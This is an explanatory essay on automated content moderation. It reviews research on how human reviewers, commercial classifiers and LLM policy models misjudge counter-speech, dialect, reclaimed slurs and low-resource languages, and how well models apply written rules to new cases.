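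LLMs played no part in this case. Meta told the Board that it uses them for a second opinion, mainly on posts that its other systems have flagged for removal. Nothing had flagged these two posts for removal, so an LLM in that role would probably never have been given them. A current LLM might well have interpreted both posts correctly, since there is plenty of writing about racism in football to train on, but the case provides no evidence either way.

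It does provide evidence against human reviewers. Meta's internal guidance listed the monkey emoji as a possible racist comparison and told reviewers to consider the whole post, including the video above a comment. The reviewers of the Irish comment therefore had the information they needed and still got it wrong. Lack of time may be part of the reason. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes contract moderators who review hundreds of items a day and have seconds to decide each one.

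Banning the emoji would not have solved Meta's problem. The Board looked at the 150 public Facebook and Instagram posts with the emoji that drew the most engagement over a year. Most were videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. In discussions of Black people, some users meant the emoji as an insult, while others were pointing out or condemning racism. Some who appeared to be Black used it about themselves, often as a joke, though the Board could not verify who they were. Timing also matters, because abuse of players surges after matches, and the Board asked Meta to monitor emojis before, during and after major tournaments.

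### Context that is withheld, misread or unrecorded

A system can "lack context" in several senses. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example of a 13-year-old who receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". The sender might be an adult stranger grooming the child or an older sibling planning a surprise present.

The platform may hold the rest of the conversation and both users' ages but give its classifier only the one message, in which case the platform has withheld the context. Or the classifier may receive the whole conversation but fail to connect the request for secrecy with an earlier question about when the child is home alone, in which case the classifier has misread the context. The context may also be unrecorded, as when nothing in the platform's records shows that the sender is the child's brother.

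Each problem needs a different solution. Engineers can give the model context that was withheld from it, although this takes more computing and reduces privacy somewhat. Better models and training data can reduce misreading. Neither approach will supply a fact that nobody wrote down, although a model can sometimes guess it from other facts.

### Repeating a claim in order to reject it

People who object to a harmful claim often have to repeat it. The sentence "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate" contains the false claim word for word. Philosophers distinguish between using words to assert something and mentioning them, which includes quoting, reporting or criticising them. A model that does not make this distinction will penalise counter-speech, the replies that challenge hateful or false posts. This is usually a misreading, because the reply itself contains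 the words that show the speaker's attitude.

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested models on hateful and false statements paired with replies that rejected them. They asked each model whether a text used the harmful words or only mentioned them, and separately whether the text was itself hateful or misinformation. GPT-4, the most accurate model they tried, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It flagged 8.9% of all replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2% of all replies to misinformation as misinformation. It was more than three times as likely to flag a reply when it had mistaken mention for use.

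Quotation marks seemed to make the problem worse, although they should help. GPT-4 flagged 25% of replies to misinformation when the replies contained quotation marks and 10% when they did not. Few replies contained them, so these figures are rough, but Gligorić and colleagues plausibly suggest that people tend to quote word for word when the language is particularly severe. Flagging also varied with the group under discussion. GPT-4 flagged 12% of replies that countered hatred of Jewish people and under 1% of those that countered hatred of migrants.

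The researchers then explained the distinction in the prompt, added some worked examples and asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering.

| | Basic prompt | Prompt explaining use and mention |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to hate speech wrongly flagged | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| Hate speech caught | 80.0% | 77.6% |
| Replies to misinformation wrongly flagged | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Misinformation caught | 92.0% | 89.6% |

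For every 1,000 replies and 1,000 hateful posts, the new prompt would let through about 73 more replies and about 24 more hateful posts. Most platforms would probably accept that tradeoff. GPT-4 is several generations old, and stronger models should need less help.

However, platforms may not want to pay for a strong model to read every post, and the improvement in large models will not protect people whose posts are judged by small ones. Sabadin and colleagues tested a 2025 guard model (an LLM trained to detect unsafe text) that is small enough to run cheaply. It flagged about 65% of the counter-speech in their test, although its developers had built it for a somewhat different task, checking requests to chatbots.

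Even a perfect understanding of quotation would not settle every case, because people can quote others to avoid responsibility for an accusation. Suppose a man posts, "My neighbour says the family at number 12 are thieves. I couldn't possibly comment." Grammatically, he has only reported an accusation. Whether he is also making it depends on what he wants his readers to believe, and he may have deliberately avoided writing that down.

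### Five commercial moderation services

Many websites buy their moderation software instead of building it. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured how often five widely used services make each kind of mistake. During 2024 they sent the services more than five million queries, drawn from four collections of English text that people had already labelled as hateful or not. They used roughly equal amounts of hateful and non-hateful text.

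The table shows results for three of the collections. The first number in each cell is the percentage of harmless texts that the service flagged, and the second is the percentage of hateful texts that it missed.

| Service | Long comments, open hate | Short posts, open hate | Posts with implied hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 |
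| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 |

No service did well throughout. OpenAI's flagged 41% of the harmless short posts and missed 53% of the implied hate. A customer who lowered the threshold to catch more implied hate would lose even more harmless posts. Amazon's service was much better on long comments than on short posts, and Hartmann and colleagues think that length helped all five. A comment of about 50 words brings some of its context with it. (Perspective's good result here may flatter it, because the Google company that developed it also published that collection.)

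To find out why the services made mistakes, the researchers measured how much each word raised or lowered the score. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" often raised it even in harmless sentences. In one set of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385. Words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered scores, which let through insults in polite language.

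Two of the researchers also read a sample of about 2,000 mistakes. Among OpenAI's wrongful flags, 15% were neutral sentences that named a group, 10% were reclaimed slurs, 7% were in dialect and 6% were counter-speech. The two researchers marked between 9% and 17% of each service's wrongful flags as "unsure", sometimes because they couldn't tell why the service had erred and sometimes because they needed more context to judge the text themselves. They also disagreed with some of the original labels. The error rates in the table therefore partly reflect how hard it is for anyone to judge a sentence on its own.

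The audit withheld nearly everything except the text, so it doesn't show how the services would perform if they also had the thread or the forum's topic. Hartmann and colleagues recommend research on adding this information. Their results also describe the services as they were in 2024, and platforms have since been turning to LLMs. But the third premise was plainly false for a website that sends single comments to such a service and deletes any that score too high.

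### Dialect

Over 30 million people speak African American English, which has its own regular grammar. Sabadin and colleagues summarise a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues found that models trained on popular hate-speech collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect as offensive. People labelling tweets were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in. The labellers had lacked this context, and the models learned from their labels to misread the dialect even when no context was missing.

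Tests since 2025 suggest that the problem persists, at least in some systems. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used open toxicity model scored text in African American English as 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as text in Standard American English. That model is an older kind of classifier, and the evidence about LLMs is less direct. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models, after reading a passage in the dialect, still preferred to continue it in Standard American English. Constructions such as "ain't nobody" triggered the strongest preference. A model may prefer standard grammar without rating the dialect as offensive, so this result is a reason to test LLM moderators for the bias but doesn't prove that they have it.

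More data of the same kind is unlikely to help. As Sabadin and colleagues point out, English has more training data than any other language, but models still misread one of its dialects. The labels need to come from people who understand the dialect.

### Reclaimed words

Reclaimed slurs are harder to moderate because the same sentence can be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 100 posts for each of three slurs (the n-word, a homophobic slur and the b-word). They asked 21 people from the groups these slurs target whether a moderation system should report each post, once supposing that its author belonged to the group and once supposing that the author did not. For the n-word and the homophobic slur, people generally wanted fewer posts reported when they supposed that the author belonged to the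 group.

The researchers compared these answers with Perspective's scores. For posts containing the n-word, the average gap between the score and the proportion of people who would report the post was 0.14 if the author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author was Black. Perspective had no information about who wrote the posts, and in effect it treated everyone as an outsider. One of the posts it scored inaccurately was a paraphrase of a lyric by the rapper Noname.

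People from the same group also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement did not exceed 0.33 on any question. The sample was small and recruited through networks of AI researchers, so it can't represent whole communities. The participants also saw only the text, without the profile or replies they would normally look at. Seeing those might remove some of the disagreement, but interviews suggested that some of it came from the participants' own histories with the words.

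*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), a later study of the same posts, tested whether eight LLM systems could tell reclaimed from derogatory uses. The systems' agreement with the majority of annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is again chance, and almost every system scored below 0 on the n-word. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. One guard model flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

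Definitions also helped a model called ShieldGemma make fewer wrongful flags, but only by making it more lenient towards both reclaimed and derogatory posts. It did not get much better at telling the two apart. For use and mention, by contrast, an explanation in the prompt removed most of the errors.

These results probably make the systems look worse than they are. The models date from around 2024, and they were scored against a majority vote on posts that people could barely agree about. The researchers also asked the annotators to assume that the author was an insider, whereas the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. But a stronger model would still face a limit, as a simple example shows.

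Suppose 1,000 posts consist of the same five words, including a reclaimed slur. Group members wrote 800 of them to greet friends, and outsiders wrote the other 200 to insult strangers. A system that has only the text must treat them all alike. It can either leave up 200 insults or remove 800 greetings, so it can't be right more than 80% of the time, however intelligent it is.

If the system can also guess from each author's profile whether they belong to the group, and is right 90% of the time, it removes 180 of the insults and 80 of the greetings. Total errors fall from 200 to 100, but 31% of the posts it removes are greetings. If the platform considers removing an insider's greeting worse than missing an insult, it might do better to leave everything up.

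*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that used tweets and profile descriptions to estimate whether each author was LGBTQ+, then used that estimate to help identify reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. The system did about as well as a model that had only the text. A better estimate might help more, but the platform would be compiling a list of its users' probable sexualities, which would be dangerous in many countries. The platform could ask users instead, but people who want to insult others would soon learn which answer to give.

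### Languages with little training data

Models struggle with many languages even before they have to account for who is speaking. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 people who build language tools or detect harmful content in languages including Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. The interviews show how errors happen but can't provide error rates.

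The harm in some posts depends on local meanings that change quickly. A researcher who works on Swahili recalled that people used *madoadoa*, meaning "spots", to stir up hatred around Kenya's 2007 election. By the 2022 election they had switched to *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"), from a popular song. A model trained on the earlier posts would have learned the wrong word. In India, activists and survivors of harassment helped a Tamil researcher's team discover that people were using "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear the burka.

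Others come from software designed with English in mind. Before training a classifier, engineers often reduce words to their roots, so that "beautiful" and "beautify" count as the same word. A Tamil root can take thousands of endings, and existing tools make more mistakes with Tamil than with English. One tool cuts a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, down to a word for "sprout", and the classifier then ignores it. LLMs don't usually need this step, but they still split words into pieces based on how often sequences of letters occur, and the interviewees said this method splits words in languages such as Quechua at the wrong points.

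Human review has similar gaps. One interviewee's company assigned Kenyan moderators to label posts in Swahili dialects they did not understand, much as Meta sent a Portuguese post to someone who couldn't read it. Another interviewee recalled a company that had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring.

Sabadin and colleagues measured the gap between languages by testing five open systems in eleven languages. In each language, they gave the systems hateful statements without slurs or swearing, and harmless statements that resembled hate speech, such as counter-speech. The table compares two sizes of the same 2025 guard model. A model's score is the probability that it ranks a random hateful statement above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The native speakers' score is the average of their accuracy on each kind of statement, which is on the same scale.

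| Language | Smaller model | Larger model | Individual native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger model was much better in nine of the languages, but hardly better in Arabic and no better in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, as many people type it. It missed 9% of the hateful statements in English and 77% in Hindi. Two of the three researchers work for an online safety company, but they used public models and test sets. The guard models were again used outside their intended task. Even so, native speakers could judge these statements from the text alone, so the models must have been misreading them. In principle, better models and data can fix that.

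Adding data has not always worked. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a test for Southeast Asian languages, found that extra training on labelled hate speech made models worse in Malay, Thai and Indonesian. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that detection was particularly poor for non-European languages, but also worse in English than in several European languages with fewer resources. Shahid and colleagues add that a single label per post can hide real differences. One Tamil word means "I could not recognise you" in one region and "to neglect someone" in another, so a model trained on a label that is right for one region learns the wrong meaning for the other.

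The same research on enforcement found that, across languages, about half of all hateful tweets were in the 3.2% with the highest scores. A team with a million tweets to check could therefore find roughly half of the hateful ones by reading 32,000. Removing all 32,000 automatically would also remove many posts that are merely rude, so scores of this quality are good enough for deciding what people should read first but not what to remove.

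### What Meta says its newer systems can do

Meta is more optimistic. In March, it announced that its newer AI systems cover many more languages than the old ones and can "adapt to understand cultural nuance", including niche subcultures, regional code words, emoji meanings and slang (Meta, 2026). If they do this reliably, they should catch posts like the Brazilian one.

Someone who knows a new code word can explain it in one sentence in an LLM's prompt, and the model can start using that explanation the same day. A company that pays local experts to write such explanations could plausibly respond to new insults much faster than before. It would still need the experts, because an insult may be well established among the people it targets before the company's staff hear of it.

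The early results Meta published concern scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation, and they include no error rates for particular languages or dialects. A system may also work in a language without being accurate in it. One of the guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested was trained on Arabic and Hindi, among other languages, but was close to guessing in both. Meta could support its claim by having native speakers write pairs of posts that look alike but differ in meaning, then publishing how often its systems and its reviewers get each one right.

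Unrecorded context would remain a problem for an LLM, but some human moderators lack it too. A contractor reviewing posts from another continent doesn't know that two users are sisters, or that a man who uses a slur about himself is gay, so replacing her with an LLM loses none of that knowledge. The volunteer who runs a group of 200 people may know both facts, or know whom to ask. An LLM could ask the person who posted, but it would have only that person's answer to go on, while the volunteer may have known them for years.

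## Applying a written rule to a new case

The fourth premise is that software can apply norms to new cases at least as well as people do. Written rules should be the easiest test of this premise because the norm is already stated.

### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that any general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. He later called this feature of rules their "open texture" and considered it an advantage, because it lets people interpret a rule sensibly in cases its writers did not foresee.

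Logic can't settle borderline cases, which Hart says fall in a rule's penumbra. A toy car isn't already classified, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether it counts as a vehicle. Hart grants that a sound decision seems to depend on some idea of what the rule ought to be. A petrol-driven toy car is worse than a bicycle if the park's rule is meant to keep the place quiet, but the bicycle is probably worse if the rule is meant to protect toddlers.

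Moderation rules have the same problem. Suppose a platform bans insults aimed at "private individuals". Someone who has never spoken in public is in the core of that phrase, and a president is clearly outside it. The schoolteacher in post B, who cried at a public meeting, is in the penumbra. To classify the teacher, the reviewer has to decide whether the rule exists mainly to spare people humiliation or to leave public business open to criticism, and a dictionary won't help with that.

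Some philosophers doubt that a rule's wording settles even the clear cases. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, revisits Lon Fuller's reply that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself. Fuller's example was a truck from the Second World War that local people want to mount on a pedestal in the park. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the town council was not trying to keep out war memorials when it banned vehicles. Similarly, a museum might post a photograph of a 1930s shop sign with a slur on it. The post contains the banned word, but removing the post would be silly.

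Human reviewers face open texture too, so open texture is not an argument for keeping them. But it does mean that the premise covers two separate problems. A model might fail to apply the company's rule in core cases, or it might apply the rule well and still have to handle cases that the rule leaves open.

### Rules, standards and AI enforcement

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. A rule settles most of the important choices in advance, while a standard leaves them to whoever applies it. Rules are more predictable and easier to check, but they prohibit some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct.

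A platform could define a private individual as anyone who holds no public office and has fewer than 10,000 followers. That rule would protect a man with 9,000 followers who regularly harasses strangers, but not a fifteen-year-old girl who has gained 12,000 followers by posting videos of her dog. A standard against "gratuitous cruelty" would handle both cases better, but only if reviewers could agree on what it meant.

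Facebook has moved a long way towards detailed rules. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Rules*, found that its hate speech policy grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 1,600 at the end of 2024, as the company added definitions, exceptions and lists of examples. Meta then cut it to roughly 1,300 words in 2025. One reason for such detail is to get consistent decisions from thousands of reviewers. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, observe that platforms largely forbid front-line reviewers to use discretion, and write policies that leave as little as possible to judgement.

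Keydar and colleagues argue that AI enforcement undoes much of this precision. A list of banned words works like a rule, since anyone can see which word led to a removal. An LLM, however, draws on a sense of hate speech learned from its training text, so it may recognise "global bankers" as a coded reference to Jewish people even if the policy never mentions the phrase. This is often useful, but it is closer to judging by a standard than to applying a rule, and users can no longer predict the model's decisions by reading the policy.

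Comparing an LLM to a judge who applies a standard is also inexact, because the judge weighs competing interests and gives reasons, while the LLM relies on statistical patterns. Keydar and colleagues call the result "rules by the millions", meaning a huge number of tiny distinctions that the model learned and nobody wrote down.

The platform's rule permits insults against the fifteen-year-old with 12,000 followers, but a model that has learned to associate insulting teenagers with harm might remove them anyway. Most people would prefer that outcome, but it departs from the policy the company published, and the next departure might be one that most people dislike.

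Their argument is plausible, but much of it is conceptual. They illustrate it with a prompt from an online tutorial, in which a model is asked to look for hate speech but given no definition of it. A human reviewer given such a vague instruction would also have to use discretion. The harder test is whether a model follows a policy that defines its terms.

### How a policy prompt works

A policy prompt has three parts: an instruction to act as a moderator, the policy itself, and the post. Chakrabarti and colleagues' policies contain a definition, a list of what breaks the rule, a list of exceptions, and some borderline examples. A gaming forum that wanted to stop people sharing cheats might write the following.

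| Part of the policy | Hypothetical text |
|---|---|
| Definition | Cheating means using outside software or a bug to gain an advantage over other players. |
| What breaks the rule | Explaining how to cheat; offering cheats for sale. |
| Exceptions | Reporting a bug to the developers; complaining about cheats. |
| Borderline example | "Did you know you can walk through the north wall?" This breaks the rule unless the author is reporting the bug. |

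Suppose a player writes, "Whoever is selling that aiming software should be banned for life." The post mentions a cheat and a sale, so a crude filter might remove it. A model that reads the policy should classify the post as a complaint, apply the second exception and return "allowed" with a short explanation. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which the model returns a label, a probability and its reasoning. The platform can then compare the probability with a threshold, as it would with any classifier.

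OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that anyone can download and run to apply a written policy to new posts. An ordinary classifier has to infer the policy from labelled posts, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy with each post it classifies.

The main improvement is that a company can change its policy without retraining the model. If the forum decides to allow cheats in single-player games, a volunteer can add an exception and the model can apply it to the next post. OpenAI uses the same kind of tool internally when it launches products, starting with strict policies and adjusting them as it learns about the risks. It has also published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, on topics including harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges.

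Policy prompts also help when a company has a new rule but few examples of posts that break it. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes a summary of a post and a second model applies the policy to the summary. A version of the second model trained without any real rule-breaking posts found violations almost exactly as well as one trained on the full data. This approach should work as long as the summary keeps the details needed to apply the rule.

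OpenAI reports two drawbacks of gpt-oss-safeguard. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it, and reasoning about every post is slow and takes a lot of computing power. The company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal tool should examine. Even then, this reasoning has used up to 16% of the total computing power in some launches.

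Accuracy is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models received several policies at once and scored a point only if they got every one right for a given text. The larger model managed this 46.3% of the time, and the general-purpose model it was built from 32.5%. The score understates accuracy on individual policies. If there were ten policies and errors on each were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would get all ten right 46% of the time. But a platform with many rules needs them all applied correctly.

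The model's written reasoning also calls for caution, because OpenAI warns that it can include invented content, such as language that does not reflect the policy the model was given. In the gaming forum, the model could correctly allow the complaint about aiming software but cite an exception that isn't in the policy. A volunteer who relied on that explanation would be misled about why the complaint is allowed.

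### Small changes, different verdicts

Because the policy is ordinary text, rewording it can unintentionally change a model's decisions even when the meaning stays the same. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite *Policy-as-Prompt*, a 2025 paper by Palla and others, for the finding that minor changes in phrasing lead to inconsistent verdicts. The paper also raises questions of governance and accountability, which are separate from whether the verdicts are right.

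*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez and others, 2024), as Chakrabarti and colleagues summarise it, showed that classifiers of comparable accuracy can give the same post different labels. The cause can be as trivial as the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for training. LLMs that developers had trained further for moderation showed the same instability.

Suppose a company tests two models on 1,000 posts and each gets 900 right. If they make mistakes on different posts, they disagree about 200. Their accuracy gives the company no reason to prefer either model, but its choice decides what happens to 200 authors.

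Human reviewers also disagree, so the outcome for an author can depend on who reviews the post. But a team's mistakes are spread across different authors, whereas a single model repeats its mistake on every similar post, such as those by the nurse who writes about breast cancer.

### Can a model apply one criterion at a time?

If a model follows the policy in its prompt, changing the policy should change the verdict. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether it does. They point out that most test sets have one label for each text, such as safe or unsafe. A model can match those labels by recognising that a text is generally nasty, whatever rule it has been asked to apply.

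They wrote three short policies, each concerned with a different aspect of a text:

- **Surface wording:** the text is unsafe if sensitive expressions, such as sexual or violent language, are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. A passing swear word is fine.
- **Harmful intent:** the text is unsafe if its author personally expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour. Reporting or criticising it is fine.
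- **Usable instructions:** the text is unsafe if it provides practical guidance or details that someone could imitate. Merely asking for such guidance is fine.

Scoring each policy separately is not enough to show that a model can tell them apart. A test might contain three messages: a threat that includes a recipe for poison, a threat with no method, and a recipe for poison in a neutral tone. The intent policy forbids the first two, and the instructions policy forbids the first and third. A model that flags everything does not distinguish between the policies, yet it is right about two of the three messages under each. It is right under both policies only for the first message.

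Zhang and colleagues therefore applied pairs of policies to the same text, and separated the pairs that implied the same label from those that implied different labels. The second group is more revealing, because a model that always gives the same answer under both policies gets every one of those pairs wrong, while one that guesses randomly between the two labels gets 25% of them right.

The test used four existing collections of text: Civil Comments (comments from the public), X-Sensitive (sensitive social media posts), OpenAI's moderation data, and ToxicChat (real conversations between users and AI systems). The four models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B. Each model judged each text under one policy at a time.

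#### Where the labels came from

None of the collections had separate labels for the three policies, and paying people to label tens of thousands of texts would have been expensive. Zhang and colleagues instead had another model, GPT-4.1, score each text from 0 to 10 on six features without seeing the policies. They then turned the scores into labels with fixed formulas:

- Surface wording is unsafe if w > 2.
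- Intent is unsafe if h > 3, s > 3 and s − d > 2.
- Instructions are unsafe if h > 3 and either m > 4 or v > 4.

Here w is the strength of the sensitive wording, h is how much the text concerns harm, s is the author's support for what the text describes, and d is the author's distance from it, as in criticism or neutral reporting. The variable m represents step-by-step methods, and v represents vivid detail.

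In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to commit a murder without being caught. Plausible scores would be 9 for harm, 6 for support, and 0 for distance, methods and vivid detail. The intent formula labels the request unsafe because harm and support are both above 3 and support exceeds distance by 6. The instructions formula labels it safe because the user asks for a method but doesn't provide one. Llama answered "unsafe" both times. It also wrongly flagged a question about which piracy websites to avoid as containing instructions.

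To check the formulas, five people with backgrounds in language research labelled 200 of the texts, with extra cases in which the policies disagreed. On average, two labellers agreed 70% of the time about surface wording, 71% about intent and 83% about instructions. The majority's label matched the formula's in 82%, 84% and 98% of cases respectively.

#### What the models got wrong

The first column of figures in the table shows each model's accuracy on ToxicChat's original labels. The next three show its accuracy under each policy, and the last shows how often it got both answers right when the intent and instructions policies disagreed.

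| Model | Original labels | Surface wording | Intent | Instructions | Both right when intent and instructions differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 82% | 55% | 63% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 90% | 69% | 63% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 64% | 68% | 64% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 86% | 62% | 63% | 15% |

Every model scored at least 90% on the original labels but did worse than chance on the disputed pairs. Scoring below chance requires a systematic error, and Zhang and colleagues found that the models often gave the same judgement under both policies. ToxicChat was the hardest collection. On the other three, the models got between 22% and 53% of the disputed pairs right.

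The models were better at separating surface wording from the other two policies, but they made a different mistake when applying it. All four flagged too many texts for mild or joking language, including a proverb with a single swear word, even though the policy excused such cases. Under the intent policy, their errors on Civil Comments were mostly failures to flag harmful comments. GPT-5.2 caught only a third of the comments labelled as harmful, but was still right 91% of the time because most comments were harmless.

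This matters for the main selling point of policy prompts. Suppose a crime writers' forum bans usable instructions for murder but lets characters and authors say they want somebody dead. A model that can't tell the two apart would keep removing the threats, and rewriting the policy might not stop it. People reading the policy would think the forum allowed posts that it removes. Keydar and colleagues describe this gap between written rules and enforcement, and here it has been measured.

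#### How far to trust the result

The labels are the weakest part of the experiment. The formula for instructions labels a text unsafe if it concerns harm and is vivid enough, so a survivor's vivid account of a bombing could count as instructions. A model that correctly called the account safe would be marked wrong. The labels' 98% agreement with people suggests that such cases were rare, but the sample of 200 was small.

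Some of the intent labels are also debatable. One commenter complains that Somali immigrants have been unsuccessful in Canada and asks why the country would want more of them. The formula marks this as harmful intent. The comment is hostile, but under the policy, intent depended on whether the author endorsed or encouraged harmful behaviour, and a careful reader could decide that this one did not.

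The comparison with people was also uneven, because the five annotators had detailed guidelines with worked examples, including the murder question itself, while the models had a few sentences. Longer policies with examples might have helped the models, just as explaining the difference between use and mention helped GPT-4 stop penalising counter-speech. Zhang and colleagues kept the policies short on purpose because real moderation policies are often underspecified, but a company that relied on a model could write more detailed ones.

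These problems probably affect the exact figures more than the main finding. When Zhang and colleagues made the formulas stricter, the models did no better, getting 4% to 14% of the disputed pairs in ToxicChat right. The murder question is also a clear case, since the policy stated that a mere request was safe.

Their approach also suggests a remedy. Although GPT-4.1 is an older model than GPT-5.2, its answers to six simple questions about each text were enough for the formulas to match people's judgement fairly well. A platform could similarly ask a model whether a post contains a method and whether its author endorses the harm, then combine the answers using a formula that staff have written. Someone would have to choose the thresholds, but they would at least be visible.

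### Models trained to follow a policy

Unlike the four models, CoPE was built for moderation, and its developers designed its training to prevent the kind of failure that Zhang and colleagues found. They gave it the same posts many times under policies that contradicted each other. A strict hate speech policy might forbid a post that a permissive one allowed, so the model had to read the policy and could not succeed by learning which posts seem hateful.

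The training worked only if each policy had one clear answer for each post, so the developers had to find and remove ambiguities. To do this, they used the sensitivity to phrasing that Palla and others complained of. They wrote a policy, had an LLM rephrase it without changing its meaning, and used GPT-4 to label the same posts under both versions. Where the labels differed, people read the posts, decided which label was more faithful to the policy and rewrote the unclear passages. The developers repeated this process until the two versions almost always produced the same labels.

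CoPE is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card and returns a result in less than a fifth of a second on a data-centre chip. The table compares it with GPT-4o, a much larger model, on policies and posts that were not in CoPE's training data.

| Kind of content | CoPE: precision / recall | GPT-4o: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% / 93% | 97% / 78% |
| Incivility | 93% / 87% | 64% / 89% |
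| Sexual content | 96% / 83% | 95% / 72% |
| Self-harm | 83% / 93% | 84% / 93% |
| Harassment | 69% / 78% | 100% / 17% |

These are good results for such a small model, but GPT-4o was already dated when Chakrabarti and colleagues published them, and most of the tests used the researchers' own data. The two models tied on a public collection of hate speech. CoPE was weakest on harassment, the category that includes post B. In that category, 31 of every 100 posts it flagged broke no rule. CoPE is known to work only in English, and it returns a yes or no without an explanation.

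CoPE also avoids the hardest part of Zhang and colleagues' test. Its developers left out policies that require the model to infer an author's intentions or judge whether a claim is true, and policies on which people could not closely agree. Within those limits, the results are strong evidence that a model can learn to follow a written rule. They don't show that a model could infer intent by following written instructions. Chakrabarti and colleagues also did not report how often CoPE got both answers right when two policies required different answers for the same post.

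A newer kind of model reads a policy in ordinary language and returns a choice or a probability without generating text. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two of these models, Jev and Laya, on five collections of posts. Jev matched or beat specialised systems in several tests, while Laya was less consistent.

In two of the collections, the model had to name the rule that a post had broken, which tests its reading of a policy better than a simple label of safe or unsafe. One used 41 categories from Facebook's hate speech policy. Its format allowed only one answer, so the researchers had to drop 175 sentences that fell under more than one category. Such sentences might show whether a model can distinguish between the rules.

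It is uncertain whether newer general-purpose models have closed the gap. Of the four models Zhang and colleagues tested, the larger and newer ones were not reliably better. On OpenAI's moderation data, GPT-5.2 got 53% of the intent and instructions pairs right and the small Qwen model got 24%, but on ToxicChat they scored about the same. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, which may well do better. Special training also seems to help, since the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model slightly outscored GPT-5 on OpenAI's test of several policies at once. A platform could run the same kind of test as Zhang and colleagues on its own rules before giving them to a model, since theirs took only about $500 of computing.

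### Cases the rule leaves open

Reading a rule better will not settle borderline cases, because its text does not contain the answer. The annotators in Zhang and colleagues' check had written guidance and still disagreed about surface wording three times in ten. A platform can add a sentence to its policy for each new kind of case, which is how Facebook's policy grew so long, or it can let past decisions guide later ones, as courts do.

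Several recent systems take the second approach. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a post into a structured description, finds the most similar past cases and classifies the post by a vote of their labels. To change the policy, staff relabel the cases. On one dataset, the system reached 94.5% precision and 92.3% recall in its best category. *CHAIRO* (2026) describes a model that learns to produce similar cases and state the rule that connects them before judging a post. The model scored 89.2 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 84.7 for a version that derived its rules from single posts.

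Jev also generally got better at choosing the right rule when Mazzoni and Failla added similar earlier decisions to the written rules. With Laya, the earlier decisions often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling good posts from bad.

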